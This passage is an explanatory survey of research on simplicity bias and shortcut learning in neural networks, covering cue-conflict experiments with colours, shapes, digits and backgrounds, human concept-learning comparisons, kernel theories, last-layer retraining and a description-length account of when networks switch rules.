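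The same proof applies to first bit, which has a trivial program and the lowest average sensitivity in the table, so average sensitivity isn't quite the right measure either. Kövér and colleagues confirm that transformers learn first bit reliably at moderate lengths, so the result matters only for very long inputs. For majority, there are a huge number of inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume, and their transformers learned it reliably.

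### A preference that engineers can change

What is simple for a network depends partly on its designers' choices. One is the *activation function*, the fixed nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. ReLU and tanh are examples.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues compared networks with random weights and different components. Like Mingard and colleagues, they found that larger weights raised complexity in tanh networks but not in ReLU ones. Adding layers had the same effect, and Gaussian and sine activations behaved much like tanh. Connections that let a signal skip a layer lowered complexity, multiplying signals together raised it, and adding more units to each layer had no effect. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

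They then trained networks on a task where the label depends on the remainder after dividing a sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum grows. The ReLU network could fit the training data for all three divisors, but it generalized only for 10. Some networks with other activations generalized for all three after they tuned a multiplier in front of the activation, which raises or lowers the complexity that the network is biased toward. The best multiplier was larger for smaller divisors.

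Teney and colleagues' coloured-digit test is the most relevant here. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of uniform shade, and the network had to output a number proportional to the digit. The shade also indicated the right answer, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. After training, they tested the networks on images where only the digit or only the shade was informative.

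Networks that favoured low complexity relied on the shade. Accuracy on the digit was highest when the preferred complexity was moderate, and fell again when it was higher. If people wanted the network to read the digit, the intended rule was not the simplest one available, and engineers got closest to it by weakening the preference for simplicity without removing it. These were small two-layer networks, and people could recognize the best setting only if they knew which cue was intended. Complexity was not the only thing that mattered, since some activation functions failed at every setting in the arithmetic task.

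*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney and three co-authors, 2025) takes this further by letting an algorithm design the activation function for each dataset. For image classification, the algorithm started from ReLU and arrived at a function very close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, with little gain in accuracy. Researchers had apparently already found a good activation function for images by trial and error. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, and tuning the activation function closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

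The same study included images that paired a digit with a photograph, either of which predicted the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph was at chance. An activation function tuned for the photographs shifted the network towards them, but with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Transformers can be redesigned in this way too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tuned the nonlinear steps of a transformer for one task, froze them, and retrained the network from scratch. On addition and nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times as fast as the standard one. Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the designs did worse than an ordinary transformer. The gains on English text and computer code were small but transferred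 much better.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) gives mixed evidence on whether a stronger preference for simplicity makes a network more reliable when conditions change. Chang, Wang and Sun strengthened this preference in CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, by smoothing the activation function. For one model, this raised average accuracy on a set of small photographs and two newly collected versions of it from 90.7% to 92.1%. The same smoothing cut the model's accuracy from 41% to 27% under a standard attack that makes slight, deliberate changes to an image to cause an error. For wildlife photographs, milder smoothing worked best.

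The smoothing also may not have strengthened the same bias as in the other studies. Chang and colleagues compared how strongly a model reacts to coarse patterns in an image with how strongly it reacts to fine detail. *Neural Redshift* warns against confusing the frequency of patterns in an image with the frequency of the function. An image can be full of fine detail while the label changes only slowly from one image to the next. When Chang and colleagues applied an older measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, its value hardly changed as they increased the smoothing.

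### What people find simple

Psychologists have tested people on the same sort of functions. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas that varied in two-valued features, such as the size, shape and shading of their nuclei. For a fixed time, people studied a screen that separated the members of an invented species from the non-members. They then had to classify every amoeba from memory.

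Feldman tested people on 41 logically distinct types of rule with three or four features. He measured each rule's *Boolean complexity*, which is the number of features in the shortest formula for it using "and", "or" and "not", counting repeats. "Large and shaded" has a complexity of 2, while "both large and shaded, or neither" has a complexity of 4 because its formula uses each feature twice. People made more errors as the complexity increased.

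People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species, even though a rule and its opposite have the same Boolean complexity. Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in scores, which is a strong result for such a simple measure but leaves a lot of room for other influences. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later found that description length also explained well how people learn categories laid out in two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

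Feldman's set includes three-feature versions of parity and majority. He gives parity a formula length of 10 and majority a formula length of 6, and earlier experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found parity the hardest of the six types in its group. Majority is easier than parity for both people and transformers, which gives some support to the hopeful argument. On this pair, people and transformers match each other better than either matches program length, which is nearly the same for the two functions.

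Feldman found his formulas with approximate methods, and some of them aren't the shortest, so the exact lengths deserve some caution. For example, the majority of *a*, *b* and *c* can be written as "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and (*a* or *b*))", which mentions variables five times, not six. Another rule in the group that he lists at 6 needs only 4, the same as a rule that people found easier. The broad trend doesn't depend on these cases, but his claim that the lengths precisely predict the order of difficulty does.

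Boolean complexity also depends on which logical operators are allowed. Adding "exactly one of" to "and", "or" and "not" cuts three-feature parity from ten mentions of features to three, making it simpler than majority. Both sets of operators are logically valid, but human performance fits complexity measured with the smaller set, which suggests that people in this experiment were not using the larger one, at least not fluently.

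People can also learn new concepts, which makes some rules shorter to state. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe research in this tradition as building rules out of "simpler concepts or perceptual features" and measuring how complex the combination is. On that approach, any concept a person already has can be used to shorten other rules. A formula for seven-bit parity in "and", "or" and "not" needs at least 49 mentions of the bits, but someone who has learned about even and odd numbers can state the rule in a few words. They still can't see the answer at a glance, and will probably count the 1s one by one, much as the transformer does when it writes down its working.

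A rule can be easy for a person to state but hard for them to learn from examples. The hopeful argument usually relies on rules being easy to state, since people describe what they want in words that took them years to learn. Feldman's experiments measured something closer to how easily people learn rules from examples.

Feldman's results don't show whether a person would choose colour or shape in the toy case. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" each mention one feature, so both have a Boolean complexity of 1. Feldman also assigned features to roles at random, which averages out any tendency to notice one feature before another. Young children often go by shape when they learn the name of a new object, and the length of the rule can't explain that preference.

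## Which rule a network picks when several fit equally well

The seven-bit experiments compared simple functions with complicated ones in general, but a network's answer for the blue triangle depends on which of two specific cues it uses. Researchers have studied such choices by training networks on images where several cues agree, then testing them on images where the cues disagree.

### Shortcuts

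Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails when conditions change. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may identify cows by the grass and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Another network, trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scans. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others, but it did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

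A shortcut differs from *overfitting*, in which a network fits quirks of the training images that don't recur in new ones. In the stars-and-moons experiment, memorizing each training image would have been overfitting, sorting by location was a shortcut, and sorting by shape was the intended rule.

| Rule | Training images | New images from the same source | Images from changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
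| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended rule | Works | Works | Works |

Collecting more images from the same source doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut, since most of the new cows will also be standing on grass. However, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) predict in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of training data can change which cue a network uses.

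The last column of the table depends on what someone wants the network to learn. "Go by colour" is a shortcut for the makers of the shape game but the intended rule for the paint sorters. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe shortcut learning as generalizing in an unintended direction, not as a failure to generalize. Animals also learn shortcuts. In one maze experiment, rats seemed to distinguish colours that their eyes can barely tell apart, but the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint.

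### Colour against size, shape and orientation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment very close to the toy case. (A DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers.) They used computer-drawn shapes on a black background, sorted into three classes. In the training images, colour, size, shape and orientation all varied together, so any one of these four cues was enough for a perfect score. For example, every image in one class might show a small red square at one angle, and every image in the next a larger green ellipse at another angle.

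The test images mixed the cues in every combination. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network four times, treating a different cue as the right answer each time. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour is the right answer and 33.3% when any other cue is, because with three classes each of the other cues agrees with colour a third of the time.

A plain fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer were each trained ten times from different starting weights. All three relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. The plain network and the transformer scored at chance on every other feature, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the class, the networks relied mainly on size. On this evidence, a network trained on red triangles and blue squares would probably put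 the blue triangle in class B, the wrong answer for the shape game.

To see whether simplicity could explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn the cue's labels with less than 1% training error. No version they tried could do this for orientation, so its estimate is a lower limit.

| Cue | Weights needed | Rank in ResNet20's choices | Rank in the basin test |
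|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The paper presents these numbers as estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, but the smallest ResNet20 for a task can be very different from the shortest program. The numbers measure what is simple for this kind of network, so they are useful for predicting what it will do. They also show how far this can be from simplicity in the everyday sense. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" are equally short in English, but the shape rule needed about 15 times as many weights.

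The basin test (the last column) concerns how much of the space of possible weights leads to each cue. Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks to use a chosen cue by labelling the full mixture of images according to that cue. They then added random noise to the weights, retrained the networks on the ambiguous training set, and recorded how much noise it took to make a network stop using its original cue. Networks that used colour kept using it even when the noise was large. Networks that used other cues drifted towards colour, and those that used orientation did so after the least noise.

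The order in this test doesn't quite match the order of complexity. Shape withstood more noise than size, although shape needed nearly four times as many weights and ResNet20 relied on it less. Simplicity therefore predicts the two ends of the ranking but not the middle, and four cues are too few to test a theory well. Scimeca and colleagues' theoretical explanation also has a gap, because it relies on Valle Pérez and colleagues' upper limit on *P*(*f*), which doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

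The same team ran the test on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the class. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had. The basin test gave the same order. The reliance on ethnicity is worrying because people often specifically don't want a network to use it. The networks classified ordinary test faces perfectly, but the three cues together didn't account for that score, so the networks were probably also using some cue that nobody had labelled, and tests of this kind can only detect cues that researchers think of.

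### When a simple cue crowds out a complex one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the boundary needed to separate the classes. If a number in the input is positive for one class and negative for the other, a single cut at zero separates them. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the number line, the network needs four cuts, so that feature is more complex.

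Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple cue and many banded ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue. In one run, scrambling all 249 banded cues at once had no effect on the network's performance, while scrambling the simple cue reduced it to chance. The networks could use the banded cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple cue was gone. For a network with one hidden layer and a three-band cue, Shah and colleagues proved that training strengthens the weights on the simple cue and leaves those on the banded cue close to their starting values. This holds even if the simple cue separates the classes by a much narrower gap.

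In an image version of the experiment, each image in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other showed a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly by the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles at random didn't change their accuracy, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had only the vehicles to learn from. Someone who built this training set to get a vehicle classifier would have ended up with a digit classifier. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks didn't help, because none of them used the vehicles.

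In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue less reliable than the complex ones. The best single cut on the simple cue was right 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band cues was still right 100% of the time. The networks relied on the simple cue anyway, which led them to get about 5% of the test examples wrong even without any distribution shift. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions to the simple cue instead of learning a cue that explained them.

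Networks can learn a harder cue when the simple one is wrong often enough. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) used small black-and-white images with two cues: how a set of pixels was scattered, and which combination of "+" and "×" symbols appeared. A network trained on both cues scored 96% on images with only the scattered pixels and 33% (chance) on images with only the symbols. Learned separately, the scatter took about 95 passes through the training data and the symbols about 850. But when the scatter was misleading in 23% of the training images, the network scored 85% on the symbols and 77% on the scatter. That error rate was evidently high enough to make the network learn the harder cue, whereas a rate of 5% was not in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

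Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial images because nobody has a general definition of a "feature". The two cues are obvious when an experimenter joins an image of a digit to an image of a truck, but cues are much harder to identify in an ordinary photograph. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from more natural data. It reports that when texture determines an image's class, networks often learn from a few coarse patterns, even though a large number of finer ones would predict the class better.

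### Predictivity and availability

The networks relied on the 95% cue, so they do not choose cues purely by how well they predict the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

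They created artificial data in which they could change each property separately. Every input was a list of 100 numbers, computed from two hidden quantities. The sign of the first quantity matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the second matched it at most that often. To make the second more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input. The multiplication adds no information, because anyone who knows how the inputs were made can still recover both quantities.

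The two cues were correlated, so even an ideal learner would rely somewhat on the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured *shortcut bias*, which is how much more a network relies on the available cue than the statistically best classifier does. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the amplified one. With an amplification of 64, a cue that was right 85% of the time could draw networks away from one that was right 90%. Adding layers increased the bias. Linear models, which have no activation functions between their layers, showed almost none, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

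Program length can't explain this preference, because "go by the first quantity" and "go by the second" are equally short, and amplifying one quantity by a factor of 64 hardly changes that. It does change the size of the weights a network needs. A signal that is 64 times as faint needs weights 64 times as large to have the same effect on the output. Any of these networks could in principle have made that adjustment, but the nonlinear ones didn't fully make it during training.

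A feature can be more available simply because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. A standard network, ResNet18, relied too much on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the class better. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

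*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, early in training, networks readily pick up the features that vary most in the raw data. This may partly explain why they often pick colour when other features fit the data equally well. In a set of red and green handwritten digits, colour alone accounted for about 25% of the variation in pixel values. Changing a digit's colour alters every pixel in it, whereas changing a 3 to an 8 alters only some of them.

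### What the kernel theories explain

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account, based on the *neural tangent kernel*. This is a formula for how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. For extremely wide networks it stays fixed during training, which makes the mathematics manageable. The formula splits whatever the network is learning into components, each with a number *λ* called its eigenvalue. In the standard case, the remaining error on a component after time *t* is proportional to

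e^(−*ηλt*)

where *η* is the learning rate. A component with ten times the eigenvalue is therefore learned ten times as fast.

Hermann and colleagues applied this to a two-layer ReLU network with two cues. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the cue's amplification and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 85% corresponds to a *μ* of about 1.04, and 90% to about 1.28. So, according to the formula, the network is more sensitive to the 85% cue once that cue's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference.

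The theory gives a reason to expect a bias towards available cues but little indication of its size, so the figure of 1.24 isn't a forecast for real networks. The proof assumes that the examples of each class are tightly bunched, which isn't true of cues that are wrong 10% or 15% of the time, and it replaces the real kernel with an approximation. The two sensitivities are also identical until one takes the ninth derivative.

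A more recent account finds shortcuts in linear networks too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider training data that fall into clusters of unequal size, such as many waterbirds on water and a few on land. They show that features associated with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. These features also keep more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, with the centres of the clusters at right angles to each other, the influence of a cluster is

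*w* = *πm* / (*σ*² + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *σ*² is the average spread within clusters. Suppose that *m* is 1 and that 95% of birds have the usual background, which gives two clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each. If *σ*² is 1, the influence of a large cluster is about 0.32 and that of a small one about 0.024, which is 13 times less. If *σ*² is 0.0001, both are almost exactly 1.

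This explains part of the disagreement about linear networks, because Hermann and colleagues assumed a very small spread, which makes the cluster sizes irrelevant. The two papers also measure different things. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best classifier. The formula for *w* describes the best linear fit to the training data, so a network that follows it is simply fitting the data. Lopsided data can favour a shortcut for almost any learner, but nonlinear networks have an additional preference for available cues, and only that preference is evidence about a network's inductive bias.

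Lim and colleagues tested their account on ResNet-18 with photographs of birds and celebrities. The labels that the network tended to follow matched the fast components better than the true labels did. The researchers found those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the match confirms that networks learn what is available to them, but they did not predict it beforehand. They also acknowledge that how fast a feature is learned can be a poor guide to its final influence. In their formulas, moving a cluster's centre further out makes its feature faster to learn but can reduce its eventual weight.

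### People and networks on the same images

None of these experiments included people, but Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, trained both people and convolutional networks on the same invented objects. Each object was made of coloured patches arranged in five segments and belonged to one of five categories. The overall arrangement of the segments, which the paper calls shape, predicted the category, and so did a second cue. The second cue differed between experiments: the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. In each experiment, 25 people learned from feedback over 300 trials, seeing each image for one second.

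When both cues were perfectly reliable, people relied on shape in the first three experiments and were at chance on images that had only the other cue. The networks favoured the other cue. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from 20% of the training images, which made the other cue more reliable. People still relied on shape, while the networks relied almost entirely on the other cue.

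The outcome was different when the second cue was the colour of the whole figure. Twelve people went by shape and 13 by colour. When colour was the more reliable cue, 7 of another 25 people went by shape. The networks went by colour in both cases. This version is the closest to the toy case, and it suggests that people don't all agree about the blue triangle either.

The networks' preference was not just a result of their earlier training. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network first trained on images designed to make it rely on shape. It used shape more than before, but still switched to the other cue when that cue was more reliable. This happened even when they let only the last of its 50 layers learn.

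In a further experiment there was no consistent shape, so people could succeed only by using the other cue. They scored 99% when that cue was the colour of the whole figure, 52% when it was patch size, 21% when it was the colour of one segment and 17% when it was the position of one patch. Chance was 20%. The networks learned all four cues. Telling another group of people what to look for, showing them examples and giving them three seconds per image made no real difference. A separate test had confirmed that people could see and locate a single patch.

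These results go against the premise that what is simple for a network is simple for people. In three of the experiments with two perfect cues, people consistently learned one rule and networks favoured another. When the networks' rule concerned the position of one patch or the colour of one segment, people failed to learn it even when they couldn't use shape instead. A rule can also be simple to state but hard for people to apply. People who were told that each category has one segment of its own colour still couldn't use the rule. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that they would have had to hold too many colours in memory at once, a limit that networks don't have.

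The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the people had a lifetime of experience with objects for which shape is a good guide, while the networks trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until they stopped improving. Some people might also have switched cues with much more practice. When shape was missing from a fifth of the images, the networks followed the more reliable cue, which was the better choice judged by the labels. A network can therefore differ from people because it fits the evidence more closely than they do.

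### Cues that a network represents but doesn't use

These experiments mostly judge a network by its answers, so they can miss cases where it represents the intended cue internally but gives it too little weight in the final decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that this often happens.

The last layer of an image classifier takes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network as usual, then keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. When the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with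 gender as the shortcut, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

In another test, they trained a network on birds that always had the matching background. It got only 38.4% right on the hardest combination, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could evidently recognize the birds, but it may have learned to do so from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs it had trained on earlier.

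Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a network from scratch on the kind of image that Shah and colleagues had built, with a digit on top and a harder cue below. When the digit predicted the class perfectly, the network got 0% right on the hardest mismatched images. A new last layer could still recover the lower cue with high accuracy when that cue was a second pair of digits or a type of clothing, but it did less well with cars and trucks. When the digit was right only 99% of the time, a new last layer recovered even the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

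So a simple cue seems to keep a network from learning a complex one only when the simple cue is perfect and much simpler. Even that may be too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and vehicles and reports that networks do respond to the vehicles if one keeps only the strongest components in a mathematical decomposition of the network.

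If the network has already learned the intended cue, a small amount of well-chosen data and a few minutes of computing may be enough to get the network to use it, without having to counter its bias toward simple cues throughout training. Until that repair is made, the network still classifies by the background or the digit, so people who rely on its answers don't benefit from what it has learned about the bird.

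The repair also depends on images in which the cues disagree and the labels follow the intended one. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the method's success mainly to a better balance of groups in the extra data. In the toy case, someone would have to supply blue triangles and red squares with the labels they want, which removes the ambiguity that simplicity was supposed to settle in the hopeful argument. Even so, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical images and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst groups but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts. People can also balance the data only for shortcuts they know about, and they would not have known about the unlabelled cue in the photographs of faces.

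## How the amount of training data changes the rule learned

Retraining the last layer takes extra images in which the cues disagree. Ordinary training sets often already contain a few of these, such as a cow on a beach, and larger sets contain more. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues (2026) treat learning as data compression and propose a theory of how much data a network needs before it switches from a shortcut to the intended rule. The theory also predicts that with still more data, the network can switch again, from the intended rule to a more complicated one.

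### A price in bits for each rule

Suppose a sender wants to give labels to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send corrections to its predictions. If the rule gives the right label a probability of *q*, the correction for that label takes −log₂ *q* bits, which is 0 bits when *q* is 1, 1 bit when *q* is 1/2, and about 3.3 bits when *q* is 1/10.

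Some labels are partly random, and the bits that this randomness costs are the same for every rule. Leaving them out, the cost of sending *N* labels with rule *p* is

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D*(*p*) is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with the best possible predictions. Choosing the rule with the lowest total is known as the minimum description length principle. Marty and colleagues' hypothesis is that trained networks behave as if they followed it.

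Here is an invented example. The complex rule in it uses background signatures, such as marks that identify the hospital an X-ray came from.

| Rule | Fixed cost in bits | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 100,000 | Total for 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 200 | 0.30 | 500 | 30,200 | 600,200 |
| Intended rule | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5,050 | 10,000 | 105,000 |
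| Complex rule | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The intended rule takes 4,800 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it needs fewer bits in total after 4,800 / 0.25 = 19,200 examples. The complex rule takes another 45,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it needs the fewest bits in total after 900,000 examples. The intended rule needs the fewest only between those two sizes, and such a range does not always exist. If the intended rule took 42,000 bits to describe, the rule with the lowest total would change directly from the shortcut to the complex rule at 166,000 examples.

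### How to measure the fixed cost

Marty and colleagues estimate *L*(*p*) by *prequential coding*, so the estimate depends on how many examples a network needs to learn the rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this method with a sender and a receiver who start with identical copies of a network and agree on exactly how to train it. The receiver has the inputs but not the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the network's current predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on that labeled example. They repeat this for each remaining label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender, even though the sender transmitted no weights.

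The early labels take more bits to encode because the network still predicts badly. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the total as the area under a curve that plots the bits needed for each label against the number of examples seen. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network leaves an estimate of *L*(*p*). If there are two equally common labels, and a network guesses on the first 5,000 examples and is right from then on, the estimate is 5,000 bits. A network that needs only 200 examples gets an estimate of 200 bits, so "simple" here means easy for a particular network to learn.

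This scheme encodes only labels, not weights, so reading the remainder as the description length of the network was at first only a heuristic. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give it some support by proving that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is on average an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. Their proof subtracts the final network's code length for its own training labels, whereas Marty and colleagues' curves use unseen images, so the proof doesn't exactly cover those estimates. The two versions differ when a network memorizes. Donoway and colleagues show that with random labels the unseen-data version is close to zero, because nothing the network memorized helps it with new examples.

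### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. They used a plain network with two hidden layers to classify whether each digit was at least 5. The images came in two groups, one with low digits in green and high digits in red, and the other with the colours reversed.

In the first experiment, three-quarters of the images came from one group, so colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit always did. Colour is easier to learn, but encoding the labels using colour alone still takes at least about 0.81 bits per label. As the theory predicts, the networks used colour when the training set was small and the digit when it was large.

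The second experiment used equal groups, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit was right only 85% of the time, and chose each image's colour to match its label after flipping. They then put a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from 50 random patterns for one group and 50 for the other. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's group, use that to interpret its colour, and predict every label. The networks relied on the digit when the training set was medium-sized and on the watermark when it was large. If the flipped labels are treated as mistakes, the networks with the most data learned to reproduce them.

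Marty and colleagues located each switch by shuffling one cue at a time among the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. When they varied the task, the switch to the digit came earlier if colour was less reliable, and the switch to the watermark came earlier if the digit was less reliable. Adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and most were close to equal.

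This is good evidence, because the predictions came from networks trained on one cue at a time, while the observations came from networks that had all the cues available. But it comes from small networks and one family of simple images, because each prediction requires training many networks from scratch, which made larger tests impractical. The theory also compares rules that use entirely separate cues. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually have many partly predictive cues that interact, and that a network may blend them. Even in these experiments, the networks shifted gradually around the predicted point.

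Description length was a worse predictor in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which trained small language models on text containing both a correct multiplication rule and a false one. The false rule contained between 1 and 64 stored constants. If description length determined which rule the models favored, their preference for correct answers should have risen with the number of constants. It did seem to rise on one measure, but the paper attributes this to the models spreading their guesses over many false answers when they hadn't learned the constants. Counting constants is cruder than prequential coding, so this isn't a direct test of Marty and colleagues' theory, but it does suggest that one can't safely judge how simple a rule is for a network by looking at its formula.

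The theory also does not account for the order of the training examples. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks were slower to rely on a texture shortcut if texture predicted the label poorly early in training. Later training on images where texture predicted the label well could quickly undo this benefit.

### When more data helps

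Something like the switch from colour to digit also happens in preference models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that these models at first rely on an answer's style more than the human raters do, but rely on it less as the training data and the models grow. The larger models may account for part of the decline.

The switch to the watermark is more surprising, since people usually expect more data to make a network more reliable. In the invented example, a learner with 500,000 examples would fit the data better with the complex rule, and only the fixed penalty for that rule's complexity keeps the learner from using it. A preference for simplicity can therefore keep a network from replacing the intended rule with a complex unintended one. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes make a network more robust.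 This would be hard to do on purpose, because someone would have to know which complex rule to worry about and roughly how large its penalty is.

The protection may also be weaker in larger networks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses a similar trade-off to explain when transformers memorize and when they learn a simpler solution that generalizes. Widening part of the network made memorization more common. In the paper's model, this happens because the penalty for complexity is smaller.

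More data makes no difference if the shortcut predicts the training labels exactly as well as the intended rule. *D*(*p*) is then the same for both, so the shortcut stays 4,800 bits shorter at every dataset size. The two rules predicted the training labels equally well in most of the experiments with equally predictive cues, and they also do in the toy case.

More training data can cause a switch from the shortcut to the intended rule only if it includes examples on which the two rules disagree. Suppose the intended rule is always right and the shortcut is wrong on 1% of examples. The shortcut then needs about 0.08 extra bits per example, and the intended rule needs fewer bits in total after about 59,000 examples, about 590 of which contradict the shortcut. If half of the examples contradicted the shortcut, 4,800 examples would be enough.

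### Whether pretraining makes the intended rule cheaper

How complex a rule is for a network depends on what the network has already learned. Developers often *pretrain* a network on a large general dataset and then *fine-tune* it by training it further on the task they care about. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the intended rule simpler for the network, because the network has already learned some of the structure that the rule needs.

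If pretraining cut the intended rule from 5,000 bits to 500 in the invented example, the network would switch from the shortcut after 1,200 examples instead of 19,200. If the intended rule fell below the shortcut's 200 bits, the network would learn it even when both rules fitted the data equally well. The hopeful argument would then hold in a modified form, since the intended rule would be simplest for a network that had learned about the world first. However, pretraining could also make the complex rule simpler. If that rule fell from 50,000 bits to 5,000, the network would switch to it after 90,000 examples instead of 900,000.

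In early work on language models, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. Warstadt (2023) reviewed studies that used ambiguous grammatical examples and reported that models trained from scratch usually learned a surface rule, while pretrained models usually learned the linguistic one. He noted that the pretraining text contained some direct evidence for the linguistic rule.

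Recent tests on images gave mixed results. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch relied more on this difference in darkness, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. ImageNet includes dogs and cats, so pretraining had already covered nearly the same task. Pretraining was not enough for the Waterbirds images, where a pretrained network recognized 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land.

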